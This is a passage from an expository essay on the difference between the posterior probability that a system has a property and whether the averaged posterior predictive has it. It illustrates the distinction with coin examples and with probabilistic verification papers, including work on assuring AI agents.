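# "The system probably has the property" and "my averaged prediction has the property": telling the two claims apart

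## The two claims, and a coin that separates them

In Bayesian statistics, a person who is unsure how a system works can consider several descriptions of it. They give each description a probability, update those probabilities with test results, and make predictions by averaging over the descriptions. Someone who assesses a system this way, such as a pump or an AI model, can then make two claims that sound alike. One is that the system probably has some property, such as failing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. The other is that the averaged prediction has the property. The assessor can be certain that one claim is true and the other is false.

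Suppose that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and that an assessor who cannot see its faces gives each possibility a probability of one half. She can be sure that the coin always lands the same way, because both possible coins do, and therefore that it is not fair. But her probability of heads on the next toss has to be one half, because half her belief is on a coin that is certain to land heads and half is on a coin that cannot. Tails also gets one half, so her prediction for that toss is the same as for a fair coin.

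| Property | Probability that the coin has it | Does the averaged prediction have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always lands the same way | 1 | No |
| Fair | 0 | Yes |

### Terms and formulas

The two-headed coin and the two-tailed coin are the *candidate models*, meaning the fully specified descriptions of the system that the assessor has not ruled out. The letter θ stands for any one of them. Each candidate gives a probability p_θ(x) to every outcome x, so under the two-headed candidate heads has probability 1. The assessor's probabilities over the candidates before she sees any data are the *prior*, π(θ). Once she has data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, w(θ). She multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability which that candidate gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

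$$w(\theta)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p_\theta(D)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(\theta')\,p_{\theta'}(D)}$$

Before the first toss there are no data, and the posterior is just the prior.

Now let P be a property, such as "fair". The *posterior mass* on P is the total weight of the candidates that have it:

$$\Pr(\text{the system has }P\mid D)=\sum_{\theta\text{ has }P} w(\theta)$$

This is the probability that the system has P, provided that one of the candidates is true. The *posterior predictive* is the weighted average of the candidates' own predictions:

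$$\bar p(x)=\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\,p_\theta(x)$$

It gives the assessor's probabilities for future observations. Statisticians call any weighted average of probability distributions a *mixture*, and the posterior predictive is one. (Where the candidates form a continuum, as when a failure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, integrals replace the sums.)

Both formulas use the same weights, but the assessor checks for P at different stages. For the posterior mass, she checks each candidate separately, then adds up the weights of those that have P. For the other claim, she averages the candidates' predictions first and checks the result once. With the two-sided coin, averaging removes the property that both candidates share and introduces one that neither has.

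*Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), a reading for an MIT probability course, gives a less extreme case. A drawer holds four coins: two of type A, which land heads with probability 0.5, one of type B, with probability 0.6, and one of type C, with probability 0.9. Somebody draws a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. The weights on A, B and C move from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the second toss is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.36, or 0.668.

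Take the property "lands heads more than 65% of the time". Only type C has it, so its posterior mass is 0.36, and the coin probably lacks the property. The average, at 0.668, has it. Before the toss the figures were 0.25 and 0.625, and neither claim was true. A single head was enough to make the averaged prediction cross the line, while the claim that the coin is probably over the line stayed false. (No coin in the drawer lands heads 66.8% of the time, and whether such an average describes any coin at all is a separate problem.)

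The effect also doesn't wear off as data come in. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a paper on Bayesian prediction with transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, includes a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. With equal prior weights, the averaged probability of heads starts at 0.5 and returns to exactly 0.5 whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0 throughout. An assessor who had seen fifty of each should doubt her list of candidates, but Bayes' rule only moves weight around within the list, which is why the proviso that one of the candidates is true matters.

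### A difference in kind

The first claim assigns a probability to a fact about the system. The coin either has the same face on both sides or it doesn't, and anyone can find out by turning it over. "Probably" expresses how strongly the assessor believes that it does, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second claim needs no "probably", because a fixed posterior gives a single posterior predictive distribution, and the assessor can calculate whether it is that of a fair coin. If she then turned the coin over and found heads on both sides, she would predict heads with certainty from then on. Her old averaged prediction would still have been that of a fair coin, and it would still be a correct account of what she believed at the time.

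Both claims depend on the assessor's prior, which affects the posterior mass as well as the averaged prediction, so it is not quite right to call the first claim objective and the second subjective. They differ in that the first is about the coin and the second is about the assessor's own belief. If two colleagues disagree on whether the coin has two like faces, at least one of them is wrong, and looking at the coin will settle it. But both can be right when one reports a fair average and the other does not, since each is describing their own belief.

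The second claim also needs a date. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplies a good case for this in a footnote. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, imagines a defective machine whose output is 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. Someone takes a coin from the machine and tosses it twice, getting a tail and then a head. Bayes' rule gives these weights along the way:

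| Tosses seen | Double-headed | Double-tailed | Fair | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tail, head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The averaged prediction goes from fair to heavily lopsided and back to fair, although the coin itself never changes. The posterior probability that the coin is fair stays at 0.02 after the first toss and rises to 1 after the second. Someone told only that the assessor's prediction was 50–50 could not tell whether it came from the first row, where the coin is almost certainly not fair, or the last, where it certainly is.

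Pearl proposes that when people say they are unsure of a probability, they mean they can think of further facts, each fairly likely to be true, that would change it a good deal. He contrasts an ordinary coin with one minted in a crooked gambler's basement, to which he gives an 80% chance of being fair and 10% each of landing heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4. The average is again 0.5, and the coin is probably fair, so both claims hold. The gambler's coin, the machine's coin before any toss and the two-sided coin all give the same prediction for the next toss, but the probability that the coin is fair is 0.8 for the gambler's coin, 0.02 for the machine's and 0 for the two-sided coin.

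### Why people run them together

The two claims are hard to tell apart partly because both quantities come from the same calculation. *Posterior Inference & Prediction*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, has an example in which 14 of 100 artists sampled from the Museum of Modern Art's collection were born in 1965 or later. Combining this sample with a fairly vague prior gives a posterior for the proportion of such artists in major American modern art museums. The posterior probability that the proportion is below 20% is 0.849. The posterior mean is 0.164, which is also the posterior predictive probability that the next artist sampled was born in 1965 or later.

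So the next artist is an older one with probability 0.836, and the proportion is under 20% with probability 0.849. The two probabilities are close enough to confuse, but only because the threshold happens to be 20%. If it were 23.8%, the top of the 95% interval in Bayes Rules!, the second probability would rise to 0.975 while the first stayed at 0.836.

The vocabulary makes things worse, because statisticians use "prior" and "posterior" for probabilities of hypotheses and, with "predictive" added, for probabilities of data. The lecturer's notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), for a later year of the same course, include a reminder to tell students clearly that the two words now have two contexts. Orloff and Bloom end their reading with a warning about the same distinction.

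Ordinary English uses "the probability" for both claims. *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opens with a speaker, Lisa, who says that the probability of heads is 50%. Bostrom points out that she might be reporting her own degree of belief, or she might mean that the situation itself gives heads a 50% probability. With the two-sided coin, her sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, and its wording doesn't show which she meant.

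The mix-up would not last if it always led to bad predictions. But for a single future event the posterior predictive is the right number to use, and the philosopher David Lewis gives the reason. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, separates *credence*, a person's degree of belief, from *chance*, which belongs to the coin and the conditions of the toss whatever anyone believes. He then describes someone who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. If this person were sure of one of the hypotheses, their credence in heads should equal the chance which that hypothesis gives. They are not sure, so they weight the three chances by their confidence in each and add them, which comes to 62%. (Lewis makes an exception for someone who already has news of how the toss came out.)

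The 62% is the correct credence in heads, even though the person is certain that the coin's chance of heads is not 62%. A single bet won't reveal the difference. Pearl observes that a rational agent who thinks nature first picked a coin at random and then tossed it will bet on a single event exactly like an agent who believes in one equivalent coin. For example, someone with no idea which way a coin is loaded should bet on one toss as though the coin were fair. This equivalence no longer holds for several tosses of the same coin.

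An old disagreement about probability involves the same distinction. In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what probability of heads to give a coin that is known to be biased, when nobody knows in which direction or by how much. A frequentist, for whom a probability is a long-run proportion of outcomes, refuses to say 0.5 because that is the one value the coin cannot have. A Bayesian says 0.5. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian, and I think he is plainly right about the flip. The frequentist is answering a different question, about the coin itself, and is right that the posterior probability of the coin being fair is zero.

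Yudkowsky also denies that a coin has any "real probability", and attributes the habit of looking for one to what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy. Even if he is right, the first claim is clearly still about something in the case of the two-sided coin, because whether both faces are heads is a physical fact that doesn't depend on any theory of chance. A candidate such as "lands heads 60% of the time" is harder. Something about the coin and the way people toss it has to make that description true or false, and Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about what that could be. The distinction between the two claims doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that the candidates be different ways the system could be. On either view, reading the averaged prediction as a property of the coin is a mistake, and a fairly clear example of the mind projection fallacy.

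Before writing "probably" or "on average", an assessor has to decide what has the property, which could be a single toss, the coin, or her own prediction. She needs that answer to say which of the two quantities she is reporting, and then what the reader will use it for.

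## Working out what the property belongs to, and computing each quantity

"The robot is safe with probability 0.95" could mean that the robot's next run has a 95% chance of being safe. It could also mean that the assessor is 95% sure of something more general, such as that at least nine runs in ten are safe. These readings need different calculations, so the first step is to decide whether the property belongs to a run, to the system or to the assessor's belief.

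| The property belongs to | Example | What would settle it | What to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (a *run-level event*) | The robot crosses the room without a collision | Watching that run | The posterior predictive probability of the event |
| The system (a *system-level property*) | At least 90% of crossings are free of collisions | The robot's true collision rate | The posterior mass on the property |
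| The belief | The averaged prediction gives a safe crossing a probability of at least 0.9 | The assessor's own posterior | Yes or no, from the posterior predictive |

The third column is usually the quickest guide. You can tell from one run whether the robot crossed safely that time, but not whether it does so 90% of the time. "The robot never collides" is also a system-level property, although it may sound like a remark about runs, because one collision would refute it and no number of safe crossings would quite prove it.

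In formal verification, a branch of computer science, software checks a mathematical model of a system against a precise requirement. Researchers in this field have to define quantities like these exactly, because a program cannot compute "probably safe" until somebody has chosen a formula for it. They write requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives this example for a bank's AI agent: always, if a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a currency transaction report.

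Each run of the agent either meets that requirement or breaks it, so meeting it is a run-level event. Probabilistic temporal logics add an operator that turns such an event into a system-level property. If φ is the requirement, then P≥0.99[φ] is true of a model when its runs meet φ with probability at least 0.99.

### The satisfaction function

Each candidate model θ has some probability of producing a run that meets φ. The *satisfaction function* f gives that probability for every candidate:

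$$f(\theta)=\Pr(\text{a run meets }\varphi\mid\theta)$$

The function f comes from *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* by Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014). They study random models, such as models of biological systems, whose reaction rates aren't known exactly. They prove that f is a smooth function of the rates under mild conditions, so simulated runs at a few values of θ carry information about nearby values. They then use Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique, to estimate the whole curve from those few points. The method is Bayesian, but its uncertainty is about the height of the curve at values of θ that haven't been simulated. The definition of f doesn't specify which θ is likely, so two assessors with opposite beliefs about a system would use the same f.

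An assessor who also has a posterior w(θ) can combine it with f in two ways:

$$\bar f=\int f(\theta)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta \qquad\qquad C_r=\int \mathbf 1[f(\theta)\ge r]\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The average f̄ is the posterior predictive probability that the next run meets the requirement. In the formula for C_r, **1**[…] equals 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere, so C_r is the posterior probability that the system has the property "runs comply with probability at least r".

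Both can be estimated by simulation. To estimate f̄, the assessor draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates one run of it, notes whether the run complied, and repeats. The share of compliant runs approaches f̄. Estimating C_r takes more work, because she needs f(θ) itself for each candidate she draws, either from a formula or from many simulated runs. She can't tell from a single compliant run whether the candidate complies 60% of the time or 99%.

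### One word for several quantities

Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*, ask how confident an engineer should be, after taking measurements, that a physical system meets a requirement. They define this confidence as f̄, the posterior average of the satisfaction function f. The models they then analyse are deterministic, so the parameters and inputs fix the behaviour completely. Each model either meets the requirement for every permitted input or does not, so f is always 0 or 1. Its average f̄ is therefore the posterior mass on the models that comply, and "confidence that the system complies" describes it accurately.

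In their case study, a system with two unknown parameters had to keep its output between −0.5 and 0.5 for five time steps. The confidence was 0.0165 under a uniform prior over a wide range, and 0.779 after 200 noisy measurements of a system that does comply. They then repeated the experiment 100 times for each of six systems. Their equations imply that two of the six break the limit, with outputs that can reach about 0.57. These two had the lowest mean confidence, about 0.34 and 0.35. Two others comply narrowly and averaged 0.49, while the two that comply by a comfortable margin averaged a little over 0.7. The confidence varies across systems as a probability about the system should, although 200 measurements this noisy leave it far from 0 or 1.

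Haesaert and colleagues apply the same formula to random models, in which noise disturbs the system itself as well as the measurements. In these models, f can take any value from 0 to 1, and its average is the predictive probability that a run complies. They still call this average "confidence", though it is no longer posterior mass.

Suppose the requirement is "lands heads" and a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Then f is 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other, and the average of 0.5 is the probability that the coin always complies. For a coin known to be fair, the only candidate has f = 0.5, so the average is also 0.5. The assessor has no doubts about the fair coin, so a "confidence" of 0.5 can only describe the toss. The posterior mass on "always lands heads" is 0.5 for the first coin and 0 for the fair one.

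Both claims can also be written in the same notation. In *Probabilistic verification of partially observable dynamical systems*, Gyori, Paulin and Palaniappan (2014) use deterministic equations for a biochemical pathway, so their average is also posterior mass. They test whether this mass is at least r, and write the requirement with the operator P≥r. Here r is the degree of belief that the assessor requires, so the statement is about the belief, whereas for a random system with known parameters r would be a success rate. With r = 0.95, P≥r can therefore mean "succeeds in at least 95% of runs" or "we are at least 95% sure that it succeeds".

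In *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate (2020) keep the two levels separate. They start with a system-level requirement that already contains a threshold. Software divides the range of possible parameters into a region where the model meets the requirement, a region where it does not, and a small undecided remainder. Separately, they infer a posterior from data, then integrate it over the first region to get C_r.

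Their example is a model of an epidemic that starts with 95 susceptible and 5 infected individuals. The requirement is that the infection dies out between 100 and 150 seconds with probability greater than 0.1. In all four versions of the experiment, the posterior probability of compliance was at least 0.99 for data from a system that meets the requirement and 0 for data from one that doesn't. The 0.99 means that the chance of the infection dying out in that interval almost certainly exceeds 0.1, not that the infection will almost certainly die out then. Predicting the next run would require f̄, which the 0.99 doesn't supply.

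The results also show that the computed probability depends heavily on the posterior. With ten noisy observations per species, the posterior mean of the infection rate was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.000047. The true rate was 0.002, about 15 standard deviations away, yet the method gave a probability of 1 that the system complies. The conclusion was correct because the true and estimated parameters both lie in the compliant region. Molyneux and colleagues warn that their approximate inference is biased, so a probability of 1 from such a posterior deserves some suspicion.

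They also checked their answers by simulation, drawing 100 parameter values from the posterior and simulating 1,000 runs for each. This is the more laborious way to compute C_r, and the results agreed with those from integration. The simulation took about 13 minutes. Mapping the parameter regions took 52 minutes, but the map needs no data and can be reused when more data arrive.

"Satisfaction probability" has two meanings in this literature. Bortolussi and colleagues use it for f(θ), the chance that a run of one model satisfies the property. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, use it for the probability of drawing parameters whose model meets a threshold requirement. In their small example, a parameter is uniform between 0 and 1, and the requirement holds from 0.13 to 0.525 and from 0.89 to 1. The satisfaction probability is the combined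 length of the two intervals, 0.505.

Their larger example is a drone that flies in varying weather, so the probability describes how often suitable conditions occur rather than a degree of belief. They illustrate their method with a hypothetical result in which the satisfaction probability exceeds 0.81 with 95% confidence. This would mean that on at least 81% of days, some way of flying meets the requirement. But they describe it as showing that the drone will quite likely finish its mission with a probability of at least 81%, which is a different claim. If the requirement were a 90% chance of finishing, meeting it on 81% of days would guarantee only about a 73% chance (0.81 × 0.9) of finishing on a random day.

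Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, call f̄ *subjective satisfaction*, a better name because it at least shows that the number depends on the assessor's beliefs.

| Quantity | Names in these papers |
|---|---|
| f(θ), the chance that a run complies under one candidate | "Satisfaction probability" in Bortolussi and colleagues |
| f̄, the average of f over the posterior | "Subjective satisfaction" in Belzner and Gabor; "confidence" in Haesaert and colleagues |
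| C_r, the probability of candidates with f(θ) at least r | "Probability that the system satisfies the property" in Molyneux and colleagues; "satisfaction probability" in Cubuktepe and colleagues |

### Two failures in ten moves

Belzner and Gabor describe a mobile agent whose moves sometimes have no effect. It has watched ten of its moves, and two failed. Suppose that before these observations every failure chance p between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and that moves fail independently once p is fixed. The posterior is then Beta(3, 9), a member of a standard family of distributions for unknown probabilities. With a uniform prior, the two parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of successes plus one. The posterior mean is 3/12, or 0.25.

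The agent now has a plan that needs two successful moves, and the plan must succeed with probability at least 0.57. The satisfaction function is f(p) = (1 − p)².

The posterior predictive probability of success is the average of (1 − p)² over Beta(3, 9). It is easiest to calculate one move at a time. The first move works with probability 9/12. If it does work, the agent has seen nine successes and two failures, and its probability for the next move rises to 10/13:

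$$\bar f=\frac{9}{12}\times\frac{10}{13}\approx 0.577$$

The averaged prediction therefore meets the requirement.

A common shortcut is to estimate p and treat the estimate as the true value. The resulting single model is the *plug-in model*. With p at its posterior mean of 0.25, the plan succeeds with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, which fails the requirement. The plug-in model uses 0.75 for both moves because an agent that is certain of p learns nothing about it from the first move. Its answer is 0.0144 lower than the posterior-averaged probability, and this difference is the posterior variance of p. If the estimate were instead the observed failure frequency of 0.2, the plug-in answer would be 0.8² = 0.64, and the plan would pass easily.

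Compliance requires (1 − p)² ≥ 0.57, which holds for values of p up to about 0.245. The posterior, Beta(3, 9), puts about 53% of its mass on those values.

| Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.577 | Meets 0.57 |
| Plug-in model, p = 0.25 | 0.5625 | Does not meet 0.57 |
| Plug-in model, p = 0.2 | 0.64 | Meets 0.57 |
| Posterior mass on compliance | 0.53 | The agent complies with probability 53% |

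The 0.53 and the required 0.57 aren't comparable, because 0.53 is a degree of belief and 0.57 is a success rate. "The averaged prediction meets the requirement" is true. "The agent probably meets the requirement" is also true, but only just, and it offers little reassurance because there is a 47% chance that the agent falls short.

### Confidence that comes from more simulation

Belzner and Gabor also propose an algorithm, BV, for deciding whether a plan is acceptable. The user chooses a required success probability and a required confidence, say 95%. BV starts with a uniform distribution over f̄. It draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates one run of the plan, and updates the distribution over f̄ according to whether the run complied. It repeats these steps until 95% of that distribution lies on one side of the required probability, then accepts or rejects the plan.

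The 95% refers to the estimate of f̄. The posterior already fixes f̄ itself, at 0.577 in the two-move example. More simulated runs narrow the estimate but give the agent no new information about its moves. BV's confidence that f̄ is above 0.57 would typically be 95% after about 14,000 runs and more than 99.99% after 100,000. The probability that the agent complies would still be 53%, because the agent would still have seen only ten moves.

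BV could reach a confident verdict even with no observations. The uniform prior alone gives this plan a success probability of one third, so BV would soon reject it. Belzner and Gabor present this as an advantage, since their error bounds do not depend on how many observations the system has made. That is right for errors in estimating f̄, but an agent that wants to be surer whether it complies has to collect more data. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives a method for choosing the actions whose results would most help prove or disprove the property.

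The test of BV used a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles in random places. Each agent started in a corner with a random plan of ten moves, and a failed move took it in the opposite direction. A run met the requirement if the agent hit fewer than three obstacles. The required probability of meeting it was 0.9, and the required confidence was 0.95. Each agent's true chance of a failed move came from a uniform distribution, and each agent had ten observations of whether its moves worked.

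BV decides whether the averaged prediction, f̄, meets the requirement, but Belzner and Gabor scored its verdicts by whether the system meets it. They simulated each plan 10,000 times with the agent's true failure chance, and counted an error if BV had accepted a plan whose true success rate was below 0.9 or rejected one whose rate was at least 0.9.

BV kept both kinds of error within the 5% bound, but a variant that plugged in the observed failure frequency accepted too many bad plans. This can happen when an agent has seen no failures in ten moves. The variant then simulates a world in which moves always work, whereas under the uniform prior there is a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten moves fails.

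The result is decent evidence that averaging over the posterior guards against false acceptances better than this plug-in model does, at least in a small grid world. It does not show that BV's 95% confidence applies to the true system, and the two-move plan is a counterexample. If we drew many agents' failure chances from a uniform distribution and kept only the agents that failed twice in ten moves, BV would accept the plan for practically all of them, given enough simulation. It would be wrong for about 47% of them.

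Some features of the grid-world test probably helped BV stay within the bound. The true failure chances came from the same distribution as the prior, so the posteriors were correct on average across the agents. An assessor of a real system cannot arrange that, and Belzner and Gabor say that the bound may be closely connected to the choice of prior. They also plot errors as a share of all the situations they tested, which presumably include many clearly good or clearly bad plans, so the share of errors among accepted plans could be higher.

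The bound does not guarantee anything about a particular plan either, as Belzner and Gabor acknowledge. With the test's settings, BV rejects a plan if either of the first two simulated runs breaks the requirement. It would therefore reject a plan with an f̄ of 0.95, which should pass, at least 9.75% of the time. 28 compliant runs in a row are enough for it to accept a plan.

### What verification papers compute in 2025 and 2026

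Recent work still uses both quantities, including some work on AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. It gives each version's pass rate a Beta posterior and computes the probability that the new rate is lower than the old one by more than a margin δ. This probability is posterior mass on a system-level property, here a comparison of two systems. The verdict is "fail" if the probability is above 1 − α, "pass" if it is below β, and "inconclusive" in between.

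Suppose the old version passed 46 of 50 tests and the new one 41 of 50, with uniform priors and a margin of 5 percentage points. The predicted probability of passing the next test falls from 0.904 to 0.808, so the averaged prediction drops by well over the margin. The probability that the agent's true pass rate has dropped by more than the margin is only about 0.75. With α and β both at 0.05, the verdict is "inconclusive".

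Hau and Abate (2026) work with the predictive quantity in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They train an agent to maximize its probability of completing a task in an environment whose rules it does not know. At each step, their planner averages the probabilities of the possible next states over the agent's current belief, then updates that belief based on what happened. For the two-move plan, this would give 9/12 for the first move and 10/13 for the second. A planner that averaged once at the start and never updated would get the plug-in answer of 0.5625.

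*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) also treats the property as belonging to a run. It computes the posterior probability that a run of a program with random choices has a temporal property, given what someone has observed. It notes that standard model checkers compute only the probability before any observations.

Other requirements contain two numbers and look like statements of posterior mass, but aren't. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) notes that an expected value can misrepresent a system's behaviour, for example when results cluster around two separate values. It checks requirements such as "the total cost of a run is at most r* with probability at least α". The α describes how results vary between runs of one model, so an assessor who is unsure of the model still needs a posterior over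 models.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance*, the source of the bank example, uses a similar formula but describes it in a way that is easier to misread. The formula tests whether runs up to a certain length meet a requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper describes a positive result as a guarantee that the requirement holds "with confidence 1 − δ" across all such runs. With δ = 0.01, an agent could break the reporting rule in one run out of every hundred and still pass. A bank that read "99% confidence across all runs" might well conclude that the agent almost certainly never breaks the rule, but the formula doesn't support that conclusion because it includes no posterior.

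An assessor can also avoid weighting the candidates. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets probabilities in a model lie anywhere within given intervals and verifies the system under worst-case assumptions. For the agent with two failures in ten moves, the assessor might use the central 95% interval of the posterior, which puts the failure chance at up to about 0.52. The two-move plan's worst-case success probability is then about 0.23, far below both the predictive and the plug-in figures.

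The slightly earlier *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) separates uncertainty about which environment a policy will meet from uncertainty about how each environment behaves. Its guarantee gives a performance level, which applies within an environment, together with a risk level, the chance that a new environment will not allow that performance.

All the calculations that average over a posterior need a prior to begin with, and Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, address where it could come from. Their example is a fruit-picking robot. Its engineers may not know how often the gripper fails (x₁) or how often the robot tries again after a failure (x₂), but they do know how past missions went. If the robot positions itself correctly 90% of the time, its chance of completing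 a mission is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{0.9\,(1-x_1)}{1-0.9\,x_1x_2}$$

which is a satisfaction function in closed form. The method, EPIK, searches for distributions over x₁ and x₂ that reproduce what the engineers know about whole missions. Gerasimou and Zhao stress that this is not posterior inference. It takes place at the design stage, and its output is a prior for other methods to update.

The engineers' knowledge is a belief about a system-level quantity, the robot's success rate. In the example, a Beta distribution over that rate represents what they know from 200 past missions with an average success probability of 0.8. Under this distribution, the next mission has an 80% chance of success, and there is about a 96% chance that the robot's success rate is at least 75%.

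EPIK then chooses among the priors that fit by looking at a property for which nobody has records, such as the robot's energy consumption. In their worked example, Gerasimou and Zhao pick the prior with the highest expected consumption, to be cautious. This expected value is an average over candidate robots and doesn't give the probability that the actual robot stays within an energy budget. They leave the choice of statistic to decision-makers and mention quantiles as an alternative. A 95% quantile would support the system-level statement that, under the chosen prior, the robot's mean consumption is below a certain figure with probability 0.95.

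## Whether the averaged distribution is a model of the system

The averaged distribution is a model of the system only in special circumstances. An assessor averages over her candidates because she doesn't know which one is true. When the candidates are separate statistical models, statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that the method gives the probability of the next observation on the assumption that exactly one candidate produced all the data so far. The weights only reflect how hard the candidates are to tell apart with limited data, so weights of 0.4 and 0.6 don't mean that the system is a blend of 40% one candidate and 60% the other.

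Minka responded to a comparison in which Bayesian model averaging had done worse than other ways of combining models. He shows why with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each candidate model uses a single circle and predicts "o" inside it and "x" outside. None of the three models is right, but an equal vote among them classifies every point correctly.

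As data come in, Bayesian model averaging shifts nearly all the weight to the topmost circle instead of settling on the equal vote, because the circles are not quite symmetrical and that one fits the data slightly better than the other two. Its weight approaches 1, so the averaged prediction gets less accurate with more training data. Minka adds that this happens however small the difference is. If two candidates have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight eventually goes to the second.

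Suppose each candidate allows for 20% of the labels being wrong. Each point that one circle gets right and another gets wrong then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Over 100,000 points, the circle with the 19.99% error rate gets ten more right on average, which multiplies its odds by 4^10, or about a million. In practice, chance would probably decide the weights before then. Circles that err on different points will soon differ by dozens of correct labels by chance, and nearly all the weight will go to whichever is ahead, even if it is slightly worse.

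If one of the circles had produced the labels, the assessor would want the weight to concentrate like this, because that is how she would find out which one did.

### Averages that do describe something

A mixture describes the system when the system itself chooses at random among the mixture's components. Take a website with two servers, one that never fails and one that fails on 10% of requests. If the site sends each request to a server picked at random, the site's own failure rate is 5%. If it instead assigns each customer permanently to one server, a new customer who doesn't know which server she has should still give her first request a 5% chance of failing, but the failure rate of the service she gets will be either 0% or 10%.

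The two arrangements give different probabilities after one failure. With random routing, the next request still has a 5% chance of failing. With permanent assignment, the customer now knows that she has the bad server, so the chance rises to 10%. "The site picks a server afresh for every request" is therefore a separate candidate model, and an assessor who thinks it possible should add it to her list and give it a weight.

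A mixture can also describe where the system came from. If a factory makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers, half of all first tosses of its coins land heads. The averaged prediction then correctly describes the factory's output, although none of its coins is fair. Pearl's defective machine was a factory of this kind. Of all its coins that land tails on the first toss, 1% would land heads on the second, so the predicted 0.01 correctly describes that group of coins.

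Often no factory or similar process has picked the system at random. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) discusses an urn that holds white and coloured balls in fixed proportions that the assessor doesn't know. Her probabilities for a series of draws are the same as if somebody had picked the proportions at random and then started drawing, though nobody did. Fortini and Petrone stress that a predictive distribution is a rule for learning about future observations from past ones, not the physical mechanism that produces them. So an assessor who wants to say "5% of systems like this one fail" needs an actual population of such systems, with proportions that match her weights.

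The average may also match one of the candidates. Suppose the candidates are all the coins whose chance of heads is between 0 and 1. For a single toss, any average of these coins gives the same prediction as some coin in the set. For example, the drawer of four coins gave an average of 0.668, which is also the prediction from a single coin that lands heads 66.8% of the time. Mathematicians call such a set *closed under mixing*.

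Sequences of independent tosses are not closed in this way. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the averaged probability of heads is 0.5, and the averaged probability of two heads in a row is (0.04 + 0.64)/2, or 0.34. A coin with a fixed chance of 0.5 matches the average for one toss, but its probability of two heads is only 0.25. A coin with any other fixed chance fails to match even for one toss. The gap of 0.09 is the variance of the unknown chance, as was the gap between the posterior predictive and the plug-in model in the two-move plan, so it disappears only if the assessor is certain of the chance.

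One set of candidates is so large that it contains its own average. *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of predicting any sequence of symbols, averages over the class of *lower semicomputable semimeasures* and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1, for example because a program stops producing output. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) states that the weighted average over this class is also a member of it, and that this is false of most classes.

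*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this closure as one of the reasons for choosing a class that includes semimeasures. The closure also depends on the weights, and *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) requires that they too be lower semicomputable.

But the mixture can belong to the class and still be an improbable model. Bayes' rule multiplies a candidate's prior probability by the ratio of the probability that the candidate gave to the data to the probability that the mixture gave to them. For the mixture itself, this ratio is always 1, so the posterior probability that it is the true model always equals the prior probability, however well it predicts.

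*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes membership as the distinguishing property of this mixture but says that it isn't in itself important for prediction. Solomonoff proved that the mixture predicts well whenever the data come from a computable distribution. The expected squared errors of its predictions then add up to a finite total, even over an infinite sequence, and the bound on that total grows with the length of the shortest description of the true distribution. Hutter points out that the predictions can be good even when the posterior never identifies the true candidate, which happens when other candidates are indistinguishable from it in the long run.

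### When none of the candidates is true

So far, one of the candidate models has usually been the true one. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) reviews a standard Bayesian classification of problems where this does and doesn't hold. A problem is *M-closed* if the true model is on the list. It is *M-complete* if the true model is off the list and the assessor could write it down but uses simpler models for convenience. It is *M-open* if the true model is off the list and she can't write it down, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power. Yao thinks that M-closed problems are rare outside computer simulations.

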